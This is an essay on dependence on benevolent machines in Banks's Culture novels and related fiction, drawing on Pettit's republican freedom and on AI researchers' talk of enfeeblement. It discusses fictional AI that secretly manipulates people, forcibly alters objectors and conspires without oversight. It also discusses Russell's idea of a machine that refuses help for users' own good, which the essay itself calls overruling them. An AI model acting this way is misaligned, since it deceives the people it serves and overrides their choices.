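Contact converts other societies to the Culture's way of life, and Heath thinks the Culture's own citizens need it to do this. Work gives most people their main sense of achievement, and without it the citizens have hobbies. He says hobbies cannot give meaning to a life, because anyone could stop and nothing would change. The citizens can also choose their sex, looks, skills and lifespan, but they have nothing fixed to guide the choice. Kabe, an alien guest on Masaq', sees something like this when a few famous people announce that they will live once and die for good, and billions copy them until the fashion changes.

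Heath concludes that people who have nothing else to do with their freedom make bringing it to others their one serious purpose. In Heath's view, the Culture therefore "exists only to reproduce itself", much like the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who absorb every species they meet. A politician in *Use of Weapons* suspects something similar, though more mildly. He tells Zakalwe that the Culture wants other people to be like it and probably thinks machines should run every civilisation, which he says fewer people want.

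One of Heath's readers replied that his comparison of the Culture with the Borg fits any society, since the Idirans were also fighting to spread their way of life and even celibate sects have looked for converts. Heath also infers the Culture's purpose too quickly from what Contact does. He says the Culture is irresistible for "essentially stupid reasons", which might be true of the drug glands. But unlike a chain letter, which gives its readers nothing, the Culture's medicine gives people several centuries of health, and that is a sensible reason to want to join. The Culture also passes up chances to grow, as it did when it left Earth alone.

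His claim about hobbies is also too strong. Nobody in the Culture has to raise a child or keep up a friendship, but if a parent or friend stopped, someone would mind. Most people's lives today also matter far more to their family and friends than through any effect on history.

Heath's argument about Contact's motives is stronger. If Contact's work keeps people at home from feeling useless, they have a reason to believe that other societies need their help whether or not those societies do. The Chelgrians probably did need help, but the Culture was a poor judge of whether they did.

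### The leading part

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the Culture even if its Minds behave perfectly. He is best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, but here he asks what a good future would be like to live in.

Yudkowsky starts with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the lion Aslan free Narnia from a witch. Aslan had already gathered the army and could have led it himself, so the children weren't needed. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds reduce the Culture's humans to the same position. He asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth, freedom and technology without the Minds. He argues that anyone who would prefer this, but thinks it impossible, is admitting that the Minds are a drawback to be accepted for the sake of those benefits.

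He thinks Contact doesn't help because the Minds could do its work better and faster, which leaves the humans with "cute little roles". He also finds it odd that a society should justify its pleasures by its good works, since a good life needs no such justification and people should change a life that isn't good. A purpose that consists of rescuing victims will also end when there are no more victims to rescue.

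Yudkowsky does not want to ban minds greater than human ones. He would let people grow more intelligent at a pace that suits them, until they are ready to decide what other minds to create. He thinks the first superintelligence should, if possible, not be conscious, so that it would not be a new kind of person who takes the central role from everyone else.

Readers answered him in the comments. One said that people call a plumber when the tap breaks without brooding over their lost self-reliance. Another thought that humans need the Minds to stop ambitious people from seizing power. A third disputed the comparison with Narnia because there is only one Aslan, with one plan, while the Culture has millions of Minds, which originated with humans.

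The most awkward reply came from a reader who pointed out that among six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else would then live in that person's shadow. Yudkowsky suggested that time could run at different speeds for different people, so nobody would have to worry about falling behind.

Whoever controlled those speeds would have at least as much power over people as a Hub has. People would still rely on a system they could not run or repair, at least until they had grown up a good deal. Yudkowsky has removed the rival, but this is an improvement only for those who mind the rival more than the dependence.

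It is hard to say how many people would object to living alongside Minds. Nearly everyone has had a very small part in history and the leading part in their own life, and a Mind nearby need not change either. But humanity as a whole has had the leading part on Earth until now, and in the Culture it no longer has it. Some readers feel this as a loss and others don't. When a commenter complained that Yudkowsky was listing his wishes instead of arguing for them, Yudkowsky asked what an argument about ultimate values could offer beyond images that bring out what people already care about. If he is right, the argument may not be able to go further than his question about a world without Minds.

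### The end of politics

The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026) worry more about power than about purpose. Their article, *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, is mainly about the technology leaders who praise Banks, but it rests on a reading of the novels. They argue that the books make a "post-political order" seem normal. In this order, superintelligent systems govern for everyone, and citizens are free to enjoy themselves because they have handed over the tedious work of deciding how to live together.

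On this reading, Special Circumstances shows who really holds power in the Culture. Boucher and McAvan draw on Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist and member of the Nazi party, who held that the true sovereign is whoever can decide to suspend the normal rules. Special Circumstances suspends the Culture's rules when it deals with societies that threaten the Culture's values, including "carbon fascists", who deny that machine minds have the same worth as living ones.

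Boucher and McAvan grant that Banks wrote with irony. In *Excession* (1996), a mysterious object from a far more advanced civilisation appears, and some of the Minds use it to entrap the Affront, a brutal and warlike species. The object later leaves, and an epilogue reveals that the Culture has failed a test. It had treated the Affront with less restraint than the advanced civilisation showed towards the Culture. But they think Banks's plots neutralise such doubts about the Culture, because the alternative is usually some kind of fanaticism.

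The critics' best argument is that Banks often matched the Culture against a holy war, a caste system or the Empire of Azad, and almost any tolerant society would look good beside those. Huxley regretted a similar flaw in *Brave New World*, where he gave the Savage a choice between two kinds of madness. Banks made an exception in *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), where the Gzilt have helped to plan the Culture, decided at the last moment not to join, and prospered anyway.

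The claim that politics has ended in the Culture fits the books less well. Its citizens can call a vote on anything and secede when they lose, as the Peace faction did, which gives them more formal political power than nearly anyone alive today. But the plot against the Affront partly supports the claim, because citizens can decide only the questions they know about, and the Minds behind the plot did not put it to a vote.

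### If the Minds never lied

If every Mind told the truth, answered any question and never steered anyone in secret, Gurgeh would have no grievance. Special Circumstances would have had to tell him about Azad and ask him to go. Much of its other work relies on secrecy and would also have to stop.

Even if the Minds were honest about how they influence people, some of that influence would remain. They designed Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think, and it would still do so if they explained this to every child. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality changes after he has spent a long time speaking the language of Azad instead of Marain. But parents and teachers also influence children openly, and someone who knows what Marain does can learn another language.

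If its Minds were honest, the Culture would do less harm to outsiders, though it might still do some. They could not have manipulated Chelgrian politics, but they could have argued in public for the lower castes or offered them refuge. The actual Minds misjudged how much the lower castes wanted revenge, and honest advisers could have made that mistake just as easily. But the Chelgrians would have known who was advising them and could have argued back. It would still be an open question whether the Culture has any right to remake other societies.

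Honesty would also only partly protect people who depend on the Minds' goodwill. A reader of Heath's blog post *On Iain M. Banks* asked why those in power would keep supporting people who are no use to them. One of Yudkowsky's readers quotes a line from *Consider Phlebas* in which the Culture's opponents expect the Minds to notice one day how wasteful and inefficient humans are. If the Minds never lied, people could ask them every morning whether they still cared, and believe the answer. This would protect people if only a few Minds stopped caring at a time, because they could move to other ships and Orbitals. But if most of the Minds stopped caring together, people would have a warning they couldn't act on. The complaint about power would also stand, because the Minds would still rule people even if they never lied to them.

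If the ships were honest, the complaint about purpose would still fully apply, and their honesty might make it worse. A human who works for Contact can believe that her ship needs her. If she asked an honest ship whether it could do her job better by itself, it would usually have to say yes. Ziller's audience wants the work to be his, but the people Contact helps would presumably be just as glad to get that help from the ship.

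## Which features make dependence seem degrading or benign

Few critics of the Culture would rather live in Vashti's cell. The table shows the terms of dependence in all six worlds, with short answers to the opening questions for each world at its most settled.

| World | Who decides? | What can people still do? | Do they know the truth? | Did anyone alter them to like it? | Can they leave or reverse it? | Is the caretaker reliable and well-meaning? |
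|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Machine Stops" | A Central Committee that gives way to drift | Talk and lecture, but hardly lift a book | No, most think the surface is dead | By selection, since officials kill strong infants | No, expulsion normally means death | It wears out, and has no evident mind |
| *Brave New World* | Ten Controllers | Mostly their assigned jobs | No, the state suppresses history | Yes, before and after birth | A few dissidents, if a Controller agrees | Reliable, and aims at stability |
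| "With Folded Hands" | Humanoids, under a rule nobody can amend | Very little that carries a risk | Largely, until surgery | Those who object, by surgery or drugs | No | Reliable, and means well by its own rule |
| Diaspar | Founders, through the computer | Art, study, love and games | No, they believe in the Invaders | Yes, with a fear of leaving | Only a rare Unique | Reliable and well-meaning |
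| The Axiom | An autopilot with a secret order | Very little, not even stand | No | No, though advertising shapes their tastes | Not while the autopilot is in charge | Reliable, but hides the way home |
| The Culture | Mostly Minds, though everyone votes | Almost anything, though nobody needs it | Mostly, apart from what Special Circumstances hides | Altered, mainly to be able to do more | People and groups can leave, but full reversal is doubtful | Reliable, and apparently well-meaning |

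The Culture stands alone in two columns, because only its people can vote and only they can leave more or less when they like. These differences are weaker evidence than they seem, because the Culture is the only attractive world of the six, and anything else peculiar to it would match the attraction equally well. The other five worlds also have several faults each, since an author who wants to warn readers has no reason to stop at one. Comparing the worlds two at a time helps, if we keep track of what else differs.

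### Does reliability remove the complaint?

The underground cells of "The Machine Stops" and the city of Diaspar are both sealed, and in each a false belief about the outside helps to keep people in. The Machine wears out, while Diaspar's computer has worked for a billion years. Clarke still wrote Diaspar as a failure, so breakdown is not the only thing that can make dependence seem degrading. Five of the six caretakers keep working, and the stories present four of those five worlds as bad places to live.

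Part of the objection to dependence disappears if the machine is reliable. In *The Machine Stops*, Vashti's people die because they have lost skills they eventually need. Jeserac, a tutor in *The City and the Stars*, couldn't repair the computer that runs his city, Diaspar, either. But he will never have to, so he has lost only the skill's value for its own sake.

Diaspar has other advantages. Its people are healthy, they touch one another, and nobody kills their strong infants. A reader who minds Diaspar less than the cells may be responding to any of these. The comparison shows that a reliable caretaker isn't enough to make dependence attractive. Many people might prefer forty years in a lively habitat with unreliable air pumps to eighty in a cell where everything works, but none of the six stories combines a good life with a failing machine, so the comparison can't show that reliability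 is unnecessary.

### Soma and the drug glands

Londoners in *Brave New World* take soma and citizens of the Culture get drugs from their own glands. Both cheer people up without a hangover, but only soma has become a byword for degradation. The chemistry probably matters very little. If technicians gave drug glands to an Epsilon, a member of London's lowest caste, he would have a better supply of pleasure but his brain would still be damaged. Control over the dose matters somewhat more, since the London police can spray soma on a crowd, but controlling his own dose would not repair the Epsilon's brain.

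If people have been conditioned to enjoy their dependence, their contentment is weaker evidence that the dependence is benign. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit repeats Isaiah Berlin's argument that if freedom meant only being able to do what one prefers, a prisoner who wanted to escape could free himself by learning to like prison. Since this is absurd, a person's freedom must depend on all the options open to him, including those he doesn't want. Huxley's technicians go further than the prisoner by conditioning people before birth to like the lives chosen for them.

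In *Brave New World*, the option to leave matters little to an Epsilon, who would never ask for it, but a good deal to Helmholtz, who was also grown in a bottle but can imagine another life. This comparison is cleaner than any between two books because the author, the rulers and the drug are the same for both characters.

The Culture also shapes its people, through its language, its schooling and their genes. Banks wrote that some stay closer to the basic human form for aesthetic or philosophical reasons, so at least the genetic changes are optional. A forum post, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, finds the birth rate suspicious. Anyone in the Culture could in principle raise an army of clones to share his beliefs. Since this hasn't happened, the post infers that somebody prevents it, openly or secretly. This seems fair, since a custom of having one child each would hardly restrain every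 fanatic among thirty trillion people. But preventing it would also protect the clones from a maker who wanted to design their opinions, a protection the Epsilons lacked.

The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of conditioning, because the World State also damages some embryos' brains by starving them of oxygen. Benito Hoover, a cheerful Alpha, shows roughly what conditioning does without that damage. Most readers would probably find him a little sad and an Epsilon appalling, so the damage must account for much of the horror.

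### Protection that people can refuse

The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" and the Hub of Masaq' wish nobody ill, and both could protect the people in their care from nearly all harm. They differ mainly in whether they let people take risks. The humanoids insist on protecting everyone, while the Hub lets people raft on lava and so has to accept some deaths it could have prevented.

Permission to take risks matters less than it seems to in whether dependence is degrading or benign. If the humanoids locked up every knife and stove but never touched anyone's brain, and left a house as soon as the owner asked, living with them would be like staying in an over-careful hospital, irritating but bearable for people who had chosen it. If they gave Underhill back his tools and Aurora her stove but still operated on anyone who complained, the town would still be terrifying. Most of the horror comes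 from the surgery and the humanoids' refusal to leave, while the ban on danger mainly explains why Aurora's days are empty.

The Hub can also be more relaxed because its people have altered bodies and stored minds. A fall from a cliff may harm one of them less than a slip with a kitchen knife would harm Aurora's son. A well-meaning Hub in Two Rivers might have been stricter than the one on Masaq', at least with children.

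### A frontier that few people cross

Daily life in the Culture is nearly as settled as in Diaspar. Banks wrote that the Culture had reached a rough steady state thousands of years before his stories. People in both places live for centuries and have artificial worlds to play in. But unlike the people of Diaspar, who are afraid to travel, the Culture's people are free to do so.

An open frontier offers adventure to the Culture's citizens who travel, but it also benefits the majority who are at home at any given time, because returning travellers keep them informed. A legend like the one about the Invaders could not last long among people whose neighbours had just come back from a voyage.

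The Culture is similarly careful about its simulations. The New Atlantis quotes a passage from *Look to Windward* about simulations that have become so convincing that they need artificial cues to remind people they aren't real. Banks does mention some games so absorbing that a player can forget the real world exists, but people choose to enter those and can leave with an effort. The Culture as a whole has also gone through periods when people spent much of their lives in such worlds, and has come out of them again, whereas Diaspar's computer would have corrected any such change.

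Diaspar and the Culture also differ in other important ways. Fear and a false history would keep most of Diaspar's people at home even if someone opened the tunnels, and the city has no children to ask awkward questions. The Culture is only about nine thousand years old, less than a hundred-thousandth of Diaspar's age, and Banks never had to show what its people would do after their ships had mapped the whole galaxy. For now, the frontier seems to matter mostly because it lets people find out the truth and change course.

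### Lost skill, unneeded skill and *Deep Utopia*

The ships in *WALL-E* and the Culture novels don't need the people they carry, but only the *WALL-E* passengers look degraded. They can't walk, while people aboard a Culture ship can climb, compose music and play extremely difficult games. Losing an ability therefore seems to repel audiences much more than losing the need for it. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the *WALL-E* passengers are also ignorant of their history, subject to a secret order and drawn for comedy.

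The passengers in *WALL-E* are better off than Culture citizens in one respect. Once they land on a ruined planet, any of them can become useful by learning to farm. A Culture citizen can regain a lost skill through practice but still won't be necessary to a Mind.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) presents a week of lectures on how people might live after technology has solved every practical problem. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid work and people fill their time with other activities, from deep redundancy, in which many of those activities lose their point too. Someone who jogs for her health would have no reason to continue if a pill did her heart as much good. A student might learn a language through a change to his brain instead of years of lessons. Machines might even be better at most of what parents do, though children might still want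 their parents.

Bostrom suggests several things that could make such a life worth living. People could feel intense pleasure, have experiences rich in beauty or understanding, and do things for the sake of doing them. They could adopt artificial purposes, as a golfer decides to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. They could also have purposes that come from their ties to other people and to a tradition, such as honouring the dead.

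Soma also gives pleasure, so pleasure alone can't separate a good life from life in Huxley's London. The Hub suggests something close to an artificial purpose when Ziller asks what point there is in composing. Such purposes clearly work for many people, such as those who care a great deal about golf, but they may work less well for someone who keeps remembering that she made the goal up. Bostrom considers using technology to make oneself care about a goal. That might work, but it would be conditioning, even if people did it to themselves.

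Ties to others are probably the best of the purposes Bostrom suggests, because a machine's greater skill does not weaken them. A widow who wants her brother at the funeral wants him in particular, however well someone else could mourn. But these purposes are mostly small and personal. They would not satisfy a doctor who wanted to cure a disease, and she would find only a convincing game in Bostrom's solved world.

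### Bodies, jokes and points of view

Authors often influence how readers feel about dependent people before giving any reason to feel that way. Forster makes Vashti pale, and Stanton makes the passengers in WALL-E look like huge babies. Huxley makes the lower castes small and ugly, while Banks gives his people good looks, good health and good conversation. None of these traits necessarily depends on who looks after the people.

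An author can make dependence look bad without making anyone ugly. Underhill and his family look ordinary, and Clarke made the people of Diaspar healthy and cultivated, yet most readers would be glad to leave either world. None of the six authors shows the opposite case, in which fat, feeble people in hoverchairs know the truth, vote on where the ship goes and can get off at any port. Such people might well seem to be having a pleasant time, but it is hard to be sure without the story.

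Tone also affects how threatening the caretakers seem. Jacobs, writing in The New Atlantis, lists some of his favourite ships' names, among them *Attitude Adjuster* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, and detects force beneath the gentle surface of many of them. Readers laugh at the names, which makes the ships harder to fear. The humanoids are scrupulously polite but have no sense of humour. Jacobs also writes that a Mind monitors everyone in its care to make sure they are content, which would read as a threat if it were written about the humanoids.

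The choice of characters also biases the picture. Kuno, the Savage, Underhill and Alvin are all misfits, so readers mostly see the first four worlds through people who dislike them. Banks wrote about misfits too, but many of his are outsiders, such as Horza and Ziller, and their complaints can sound like prejudice or bad temper. Contented citizens seldom speak for themselves in any of these stories.

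### Free or only well treated?

Readers might like the Culture and still wonder whether its people are free. Pettit's account of freedom begins with the slaves of ancient Rome. A slave with a kind master may do whatever he likes all day, but only with the master's permission, which can be withdrawn at any time. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as one agent's power to interfere at will in another's choices, whether or not it ever does so. Freedom as non-domination is the absence of any such power. Pettit compares a person's options to doors, and says that a person is not free if a doorkeeper can shut one whenever he pleases, even if every door is open.

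A master's kindness therefore doesn't make a slave free, and neither does the slave's skill in handling him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns his master's moods so well that the master hardly ever troubles him. The slave is better off, but it would be odd to say he is becoming free. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies these ideas to AI, adds that such a slave does what his master wants without the master having to do anything. Underhill is in this position on the drive home from the hospital, when he assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy.

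Domination requires someone who dominates. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit distinguishes between freedom from another's will and self-sufficiency, which would mean independence of everything. Forster's Machine has no evident will, so on this view Vashti's reliance on it for air is a risk but not servitude. She is unfree because the Committee can put her out on the surface. Comfortable dependence is therefore distinct from domination, although most of these stories contain both.

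The Culture's people depend on Minds, which certainly have wills. Their votes take effect when a Hub carries them out. Linter could stay on Earth because his ship decided he was sane. Contact keeps the option of interfering with people even after they have moved to another civilisation. If someone asks a Mind to stop monitoring her, it appears to do so, at least for a while, according to The New Atlantis. In each case, people have a freedom that a Mind or Contact could withhold. *Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism* (Damnjanović, 2023) calls the Culture's political structure somewhat unclear, perhaps partly because the Minds so rarely refuse anything.

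Pettit also offers a practical test of freedom, which is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ziller is rude to the Hub whenever he feels like it, but the test depends on whether he has good reason to fear the Hub, not on how brave he is. He may have such a reason, because the Hub once destroyed inhabited Orbitals.

People who hold this view call themselves republicans. They want to make the master "less of a master", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, rather than a better person. Banks did almost the reverse, making the Minds about as good as he could imagine and leaving their power over people nearly intact.

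The humanoids might count as less dominating than the Minds on one version of republican theory. Some republicans hold that power is arbitrary only if no effective, publicly known rules control it, and the humanoids never depart from their Prime Directive, which leaves them little discretion. The encyclopedia describes a community whose fixed rules regulate life down to the smallest detail, and says that most people would not want to live there. Anyone who prefers the Minds, which have enormous discretion but seldom interfere, must care about the humanoids' constant interference as well as about domination. Other republicans say that the people subject to a power must control it themselves, a condition that neither the humanoids nor the Minds would meet.

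Defenders of the Culture can reply that no society guarantees its own safeguards. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave at the mercy of three kind masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. Simpson argues that everyone is in much the same position, because enough of their neighbours could always join forces against them. In his example, upper-caste people in an Indian village once attacked Dalits, members of the lowest group in the caste system, for using the common well. If the villagers all come to reject caste, a Dalit can draw water without worry, though only their convictions protect him. If that isn't freedom, Simpson says, nobody has ever been free. He concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue. On this view, the Culture's people depend on the good character of Minds much as everyone else depends on that of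 their neighbours, and the Minds may well be more trustworthy.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that total protection is impossible but deny that every possible gang has power over its victims. Two people who live near a park might each want to attack the same runner. As long as neither knows about the other, they can't do it together, so they don't dominate her. To dominate her, they would need to share the wish, know that they shared it and see a way to act on it. The same conditions explain how citizens can restrain a government. If everybody knows that people who protest against an abuse will find support, the government has something to fear.

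The Minds could meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions very quickly, since they talk to one another constantly and some of them conspire in *Excession*. The humans could do little in response. A human tyrant needs soldiers, clerks and farmers, any of whom may refuse to work, but the Minds can run everything without human help. Simpson's argument shows that the Culture's people lack a guarantee that nobody else has either. But unlike citizens of a fairly healthy democracy, they also lack enough power of their own to make a bad ruler hesitate. They are reasonably free in relation to one another, and other Minds give them some protection against any single Mind, but they are not free in relation to all the Minds together, who treat them very well.

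That may be worth accepting. The encyclopedia treats freedom from domination as one good among several, and notes that although parents' power over small children is hard to avoid, legal rights for children made it less arbitrary without destroying family life. Something similar might be possible on an Orbital. The Culture already runs its factories with computers that aren't conscious, and it could use similar machines to run the air and power supply, with a crew of residents trained to take over. The residents would probably never need to, but a Hub that knew they could would be less of a master, and the crew would have a job that mattered.

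Another philosopher, Niko Kolodny, thinks the real evil is subordination, or standing below someone else in a hierarchy. As Pettit explains the view, a stronger party can avoid subordinating a weaker one by neither using its power nor endorsing the difference between them. The Minds are fairly good at holding back but, if the Hub's remarks about fragile little bodies are typical, less good at not endorsing the difference. However, Kolodny limits subordination to relations between natural persons, and a Mind may not be one.

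### How much each feature matters

One way to rank the features is to imagine changing each of them alone and to ask how far a reader's opinion of the six worlds would move. This is a matter of judgement, and the authors' treatment of bodies and tone makes it less certain, but the comparisons suggest roughly this order:

1. Altering people to fit the life matters most. It produces the worst scenes in *Brave New World* and "With Folded Hands", and the fear that keeps Diaspar closed. It also makes people's contentment nearly worthless as evidence.
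2. Exit and reversal come next. If the humanoids left when asked, or Vashti's neighbours could get respirators, much of the complaint would disappear. They rank below alteration because an Epsilon would never use them.
3. What people can still do is the most visible difference between the Axiom and the Culture, and it gives Diaspar most of its charm. It comes third because people can often recover their abilities if nothing prevents them, as the Axiom's captain begins to do within a day.
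4. Knowledge of the truth matters mainly because people can act on it. The captain learns that he can go home, and he goes. Underhill understands his situation perfectly well, and it does him no good.
5. Reliability and good intentions distinguish these worlds surprisingly little. A life without them would be dreadful, but Diaspar has both, and so, by their own rule, do the humanoids.
6. Who decides comes last. Readers seem willing to let the Minds run nearly everything as long as they do it well.

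This order ranks the features by how much they affect whether dependence seems degrading or benign. Pettit would put the question of who decides first, because a caretaker that answers to nobody can lock the exits, hide the truth or start altering people whenever it likes. Banks's readers may easily forget this because the Minds are such good company.

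## How AI researchers and company leaders use these stories

Some researchers who warn about AI mention *WALL-E* or E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", while several people who run AI companies prefer Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. A researcher who only wants to illustrate a danger needs a story that resembles it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, relies more on Forster's story, because he uses it to argue that comfortable dependence would be a disaster. The executives rely the most on Banks, because they say they would like to live in the world he described.

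### WALL-E as a picture of enfeeblement

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey written as a textbook chapter, describes enfeeblement as the result of many small decisions to let AI do one's thinking. Someone might use AI to find a route, then to remember facts, then to plan her finances and choose a career. Each decision makes sense by itself, but with less practice she gets worse at these tasks and has more reason to delegate the next one. Eventually she may be unable to tell when the AI's advice is bad. Grey and Segerie add that readers who have seen *WALL-E* may find that this outcome "somewhat represents the humans from that film".

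The comparison takes one sentence to make and gives a newcomer something to picture. It also fits in some ways. Nobody aboard the Axiom decided to become helpless, and the passengers take their condition for granted because they were born into it.

"Somewhat" is the right word, though, because the film is mostly about weak bodies, while Grey and Segerie worry about judgement, writing and analysis. A physically fit viewer might wrongly conclude that he is safe. The Axiom's computer also answers every question correctly, whereas Grey and Segerie fear that people will trust AI more than it deserves. Their example is someone in a mental health crisis who has grown attached to a chatbot and takes harmful advice from it.

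The film is most misleading about recovery. The captain begins to recover in an evening and wins by reaching a switch. Grey and Segerie think a society could lose so many of the skills and institutions it needs to function without AI that going back would be practically impossible, even if everyone saw the danger. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that a switch might not help because turning off an AI system that ran something like food distribution might be politically impossible.

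Critch and Krueger define enfeeblement, without using a story, as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because AI systems assist them or interfere with them. They want societies to keep measuring attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, social skills and physical health, so that somebody would notice a decline. The people in Forster's "The Machine Stops" have no such measurements and get used to each of the Machine's faults in turn.

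They also had a reason to be wary of films. The public first met the idea of dangerous AI in science fiction, they write, and sensational reporting has put some academics off the subject. They say the association with science fiction is one of the things that could stop people from taking AI risk as seriously as they should. They quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who thought it might be hard to persuade the public that real disasters could happen after so many Hollywood ones.

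Critch and Krueger are mainly interested in human extinction, so they treat enfeeblement chiefly as a possible cause of it. Their complaint is about breakdown, since people whose judgement had declined might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They also say that enfeeblement threatens the value of society as it now exists, but they leave out futures in which humanity survives without flourishing, partly to avoid debating which futures those are. The Axiom in *WALL-E* would not count as a catastrophe by that rule, since its passengers are alive and well after seven hundred years, so the film best illustrates the part of the problem they set aside.

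The survey uses a separate term, "ikigai risks", from a Japanese word for life's purpose, for cases in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does everything better. Good examples are Gay, who gives up her violin in "With Folded Hands", and Ziller, when he asks the Hub why he should bother to write a symphony. The Axiom's passengers are a poor example because they don't seem to miss having a purpose.

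### Russell's argument from "The Machine Stops"

Russell discussed Forster's story with Robert Wiblin in a 2020 interview about Russell's book *Human Compatible* for the 80,000 Hours podcast *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*. Wiblin doubted that enfeeblement would be much of a problem. He expected people to hand nearly everything over to AI within a couple of generations because the practical benefits would be so large. But he thought they would keep learning out of curiosity, as many people already learn things they don't need for their jobs, and that AI could make learning more entertaining.

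Russell answered that curiosity depends on how people live. Children who grow up in the wild without human company don't speak, he said, let alone write poetry or study physics. Scientific curiosity emerged over thousands of years of culture, and he thinks this culture rewards learning mostly because societies would collapse without it. He estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent human beings, or roughly ten years for each of the hundred billion or so who have ever lived. If machines do all the necessary work, most of the reason for this effort disappears. He thinks the habit of learning might then "decay very rapidly unless we take steps to avoid it".

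He recommended "The Machine Stops" as a good exploration of where this could lead. Everyone in the story is looked after and nobody has a useful job. He said the most useful thing they can think of to do is listen to online lectures, which he joked that Forster had invented in 1909. He called a future like this a disaster and listed it alongside nuclear war and climate change destroying the habitable environment.

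Russell was dismayed by a human race with no purpose and very little knowledge or autonomy, which would be just as bad if the Machine ran for ever. This is the usual complaint about comfortable dependence. He based it on the life Forster describes and didn't mention that the Machine stops.

Russell's argument is weakest where it relies on the example of a child alone in the forest. That child has lost her parents, her language and all human company, while a child in a rich, automated society would lose only one of her reasons to learn. The example shows that curiosity needs an upbringing, but not that it needs economic necessity. People who inherit enough to live on would be a better test, and their record is mixed. Charles Darwin never had to earn a living and still did important work, while many other heirs accomplished little. Russell could correctly reply that even Darwin lived in a society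 that needed and honoured competent people. Every society so far has needed them, so nobody yet knows how fast learning would decline in one that didn't.

Forster's story also gives Russell less support than he suggests. Vashti and her friends are still eager for ideas, and they attend lectures all day although nothing obliges them to. But they have lost all contact with the things they study, so nobody can tell a lecturer on the sea that he has got it wrong. The story supports a narrower worry than Russell's, that people with no practical use for knowledge may go on acquiring it but stop checking it.

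Wiblin then suggested that people might no longer need to go to school and could throw parties, or do whatever they found most fulfilling. Russell replied that what people find fulfilling depends heavily on their culture. He mentioned a ritual of dragging thorny ropes across the tongue, which he attributed to the Incas. He also mentioned Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, about clones who grow up knowing that they will have to give up their organs and accept it. If people can adapt to that, their contentment is weak evidence that they live well.

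This is his best point, and it would apply equally to an Epsilon in *Brave New World*. But it also creates a problem for Russell's own plan for safe AI. He wants machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences, which they would be unsure of at first and learn mainly from how people behave. Since people don't want to become feeble in the long run, he argues, a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. Wiblin found the comparison patronising. Russell agreed that it was the wrong model, because people ought to be in charge of the machines, but said that nothing in nature or human society offered a better one.

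A humanoid that told Underhill to tie his own shoelaces would be an improvement. But if three generations had grown up without tying any, a machine that studied their behaviour would find little sign that they minded. To keep refusing to tie their shoelaces, it would have to rely on what their great-grandparents wanted, or on what they themselves would want if they knew more. Either way, it would be overruling the people it served.

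Russell knows that machines can change what people want. He said he had not seen social media companies' code, but he thought an algorithm rewarded for clicks would learn to alter its users' interests and opinions until they clicked more predictably. The World State's nurses also change what people want, using sirens and electric shocks, but they do so knowingly.

Russell admitted that he had no solution to enfeeblement, but he suggested that if machines do everything we now call work, people may still be useful to one another, for instance by looking after children and the old, partly because they know what it is like to be human. These jobs now carry little prestige, and Russell thinks this is because nobody knows how to do them very well. A surgeon who mends a broken leg relies on something like a trillion dollars of research, he said, while a babysitter gets six dollars an hour and may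 eat what is in the fridge. He wanted decades of research and educational reform to begin at once, so that people could become good at caring for others. Such work would give people a practical reason to learn, but it would depend on people still preferring human carers to machines that might be more patient and never tire.

Russell had been looking for science fiction about good futures with AI, and in the same interview he turned to the Culture. He said that the Minds more or less run everything and that it isn't clear where the humans have any actual power, but that this "might be fine". If people could trust machines completely, he argued, they could safely give them as much autonomy as they liked, much as citizens of a civilised country mostly trust one another. The comparison leaves out how much stronger the Minds are than the people who trust them.

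Russell calls one of these worlds a disaster and the other, the Culture, possibly fine, although nobody in either has to learn anything. This may seem inconsistent, because by his own reasoning the Culture's people should have stopped studying long ago. He could answer that the Culture has taken the steps he was asking for, since it educates people throughout their lives and expects them to take an interest in the rest of the galaxy. But this works in the novels because Banks wrote that it did, and a real society would have to find out whether education can keep people curious when nothing depends on what they learn.

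### What company leaders have said about Banks

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has praised the Culture novels for years. Boucher and McAvan quote him calling the series "brilliant" in 2018 and saying on DeepMind's podcast in 2020 that it depicts how the universe would look after humanity has built AI and "co-exists with it". He has also called it the best picture of the future after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

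Elon Musk wrote in 2018 that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". The next year he advised readers to try *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*. He runs his personal finances through a company named Excession, and his rocket company, SpaceX, has landed boosters on sea platforms named after two spaceships in Banks's novels. Mark Zuckerberg chose *The Player of Games* for his book club in 2015. Jeff Bezos called Banks a huge personal favourite when Amazon was planning a television version of the novels. Amazon later cancelled the project.

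These remarks show that the speakers like the Culture, but the remarks are too short to show which parts of it they like. Hassabis speaks of humans and AI living side by side, which is true of the novels, but he doesn't mention that the Minds are in charge. Musk identifies with the Culture's anarchism, though anarchists usually object to anyone having as much power as a Mind.

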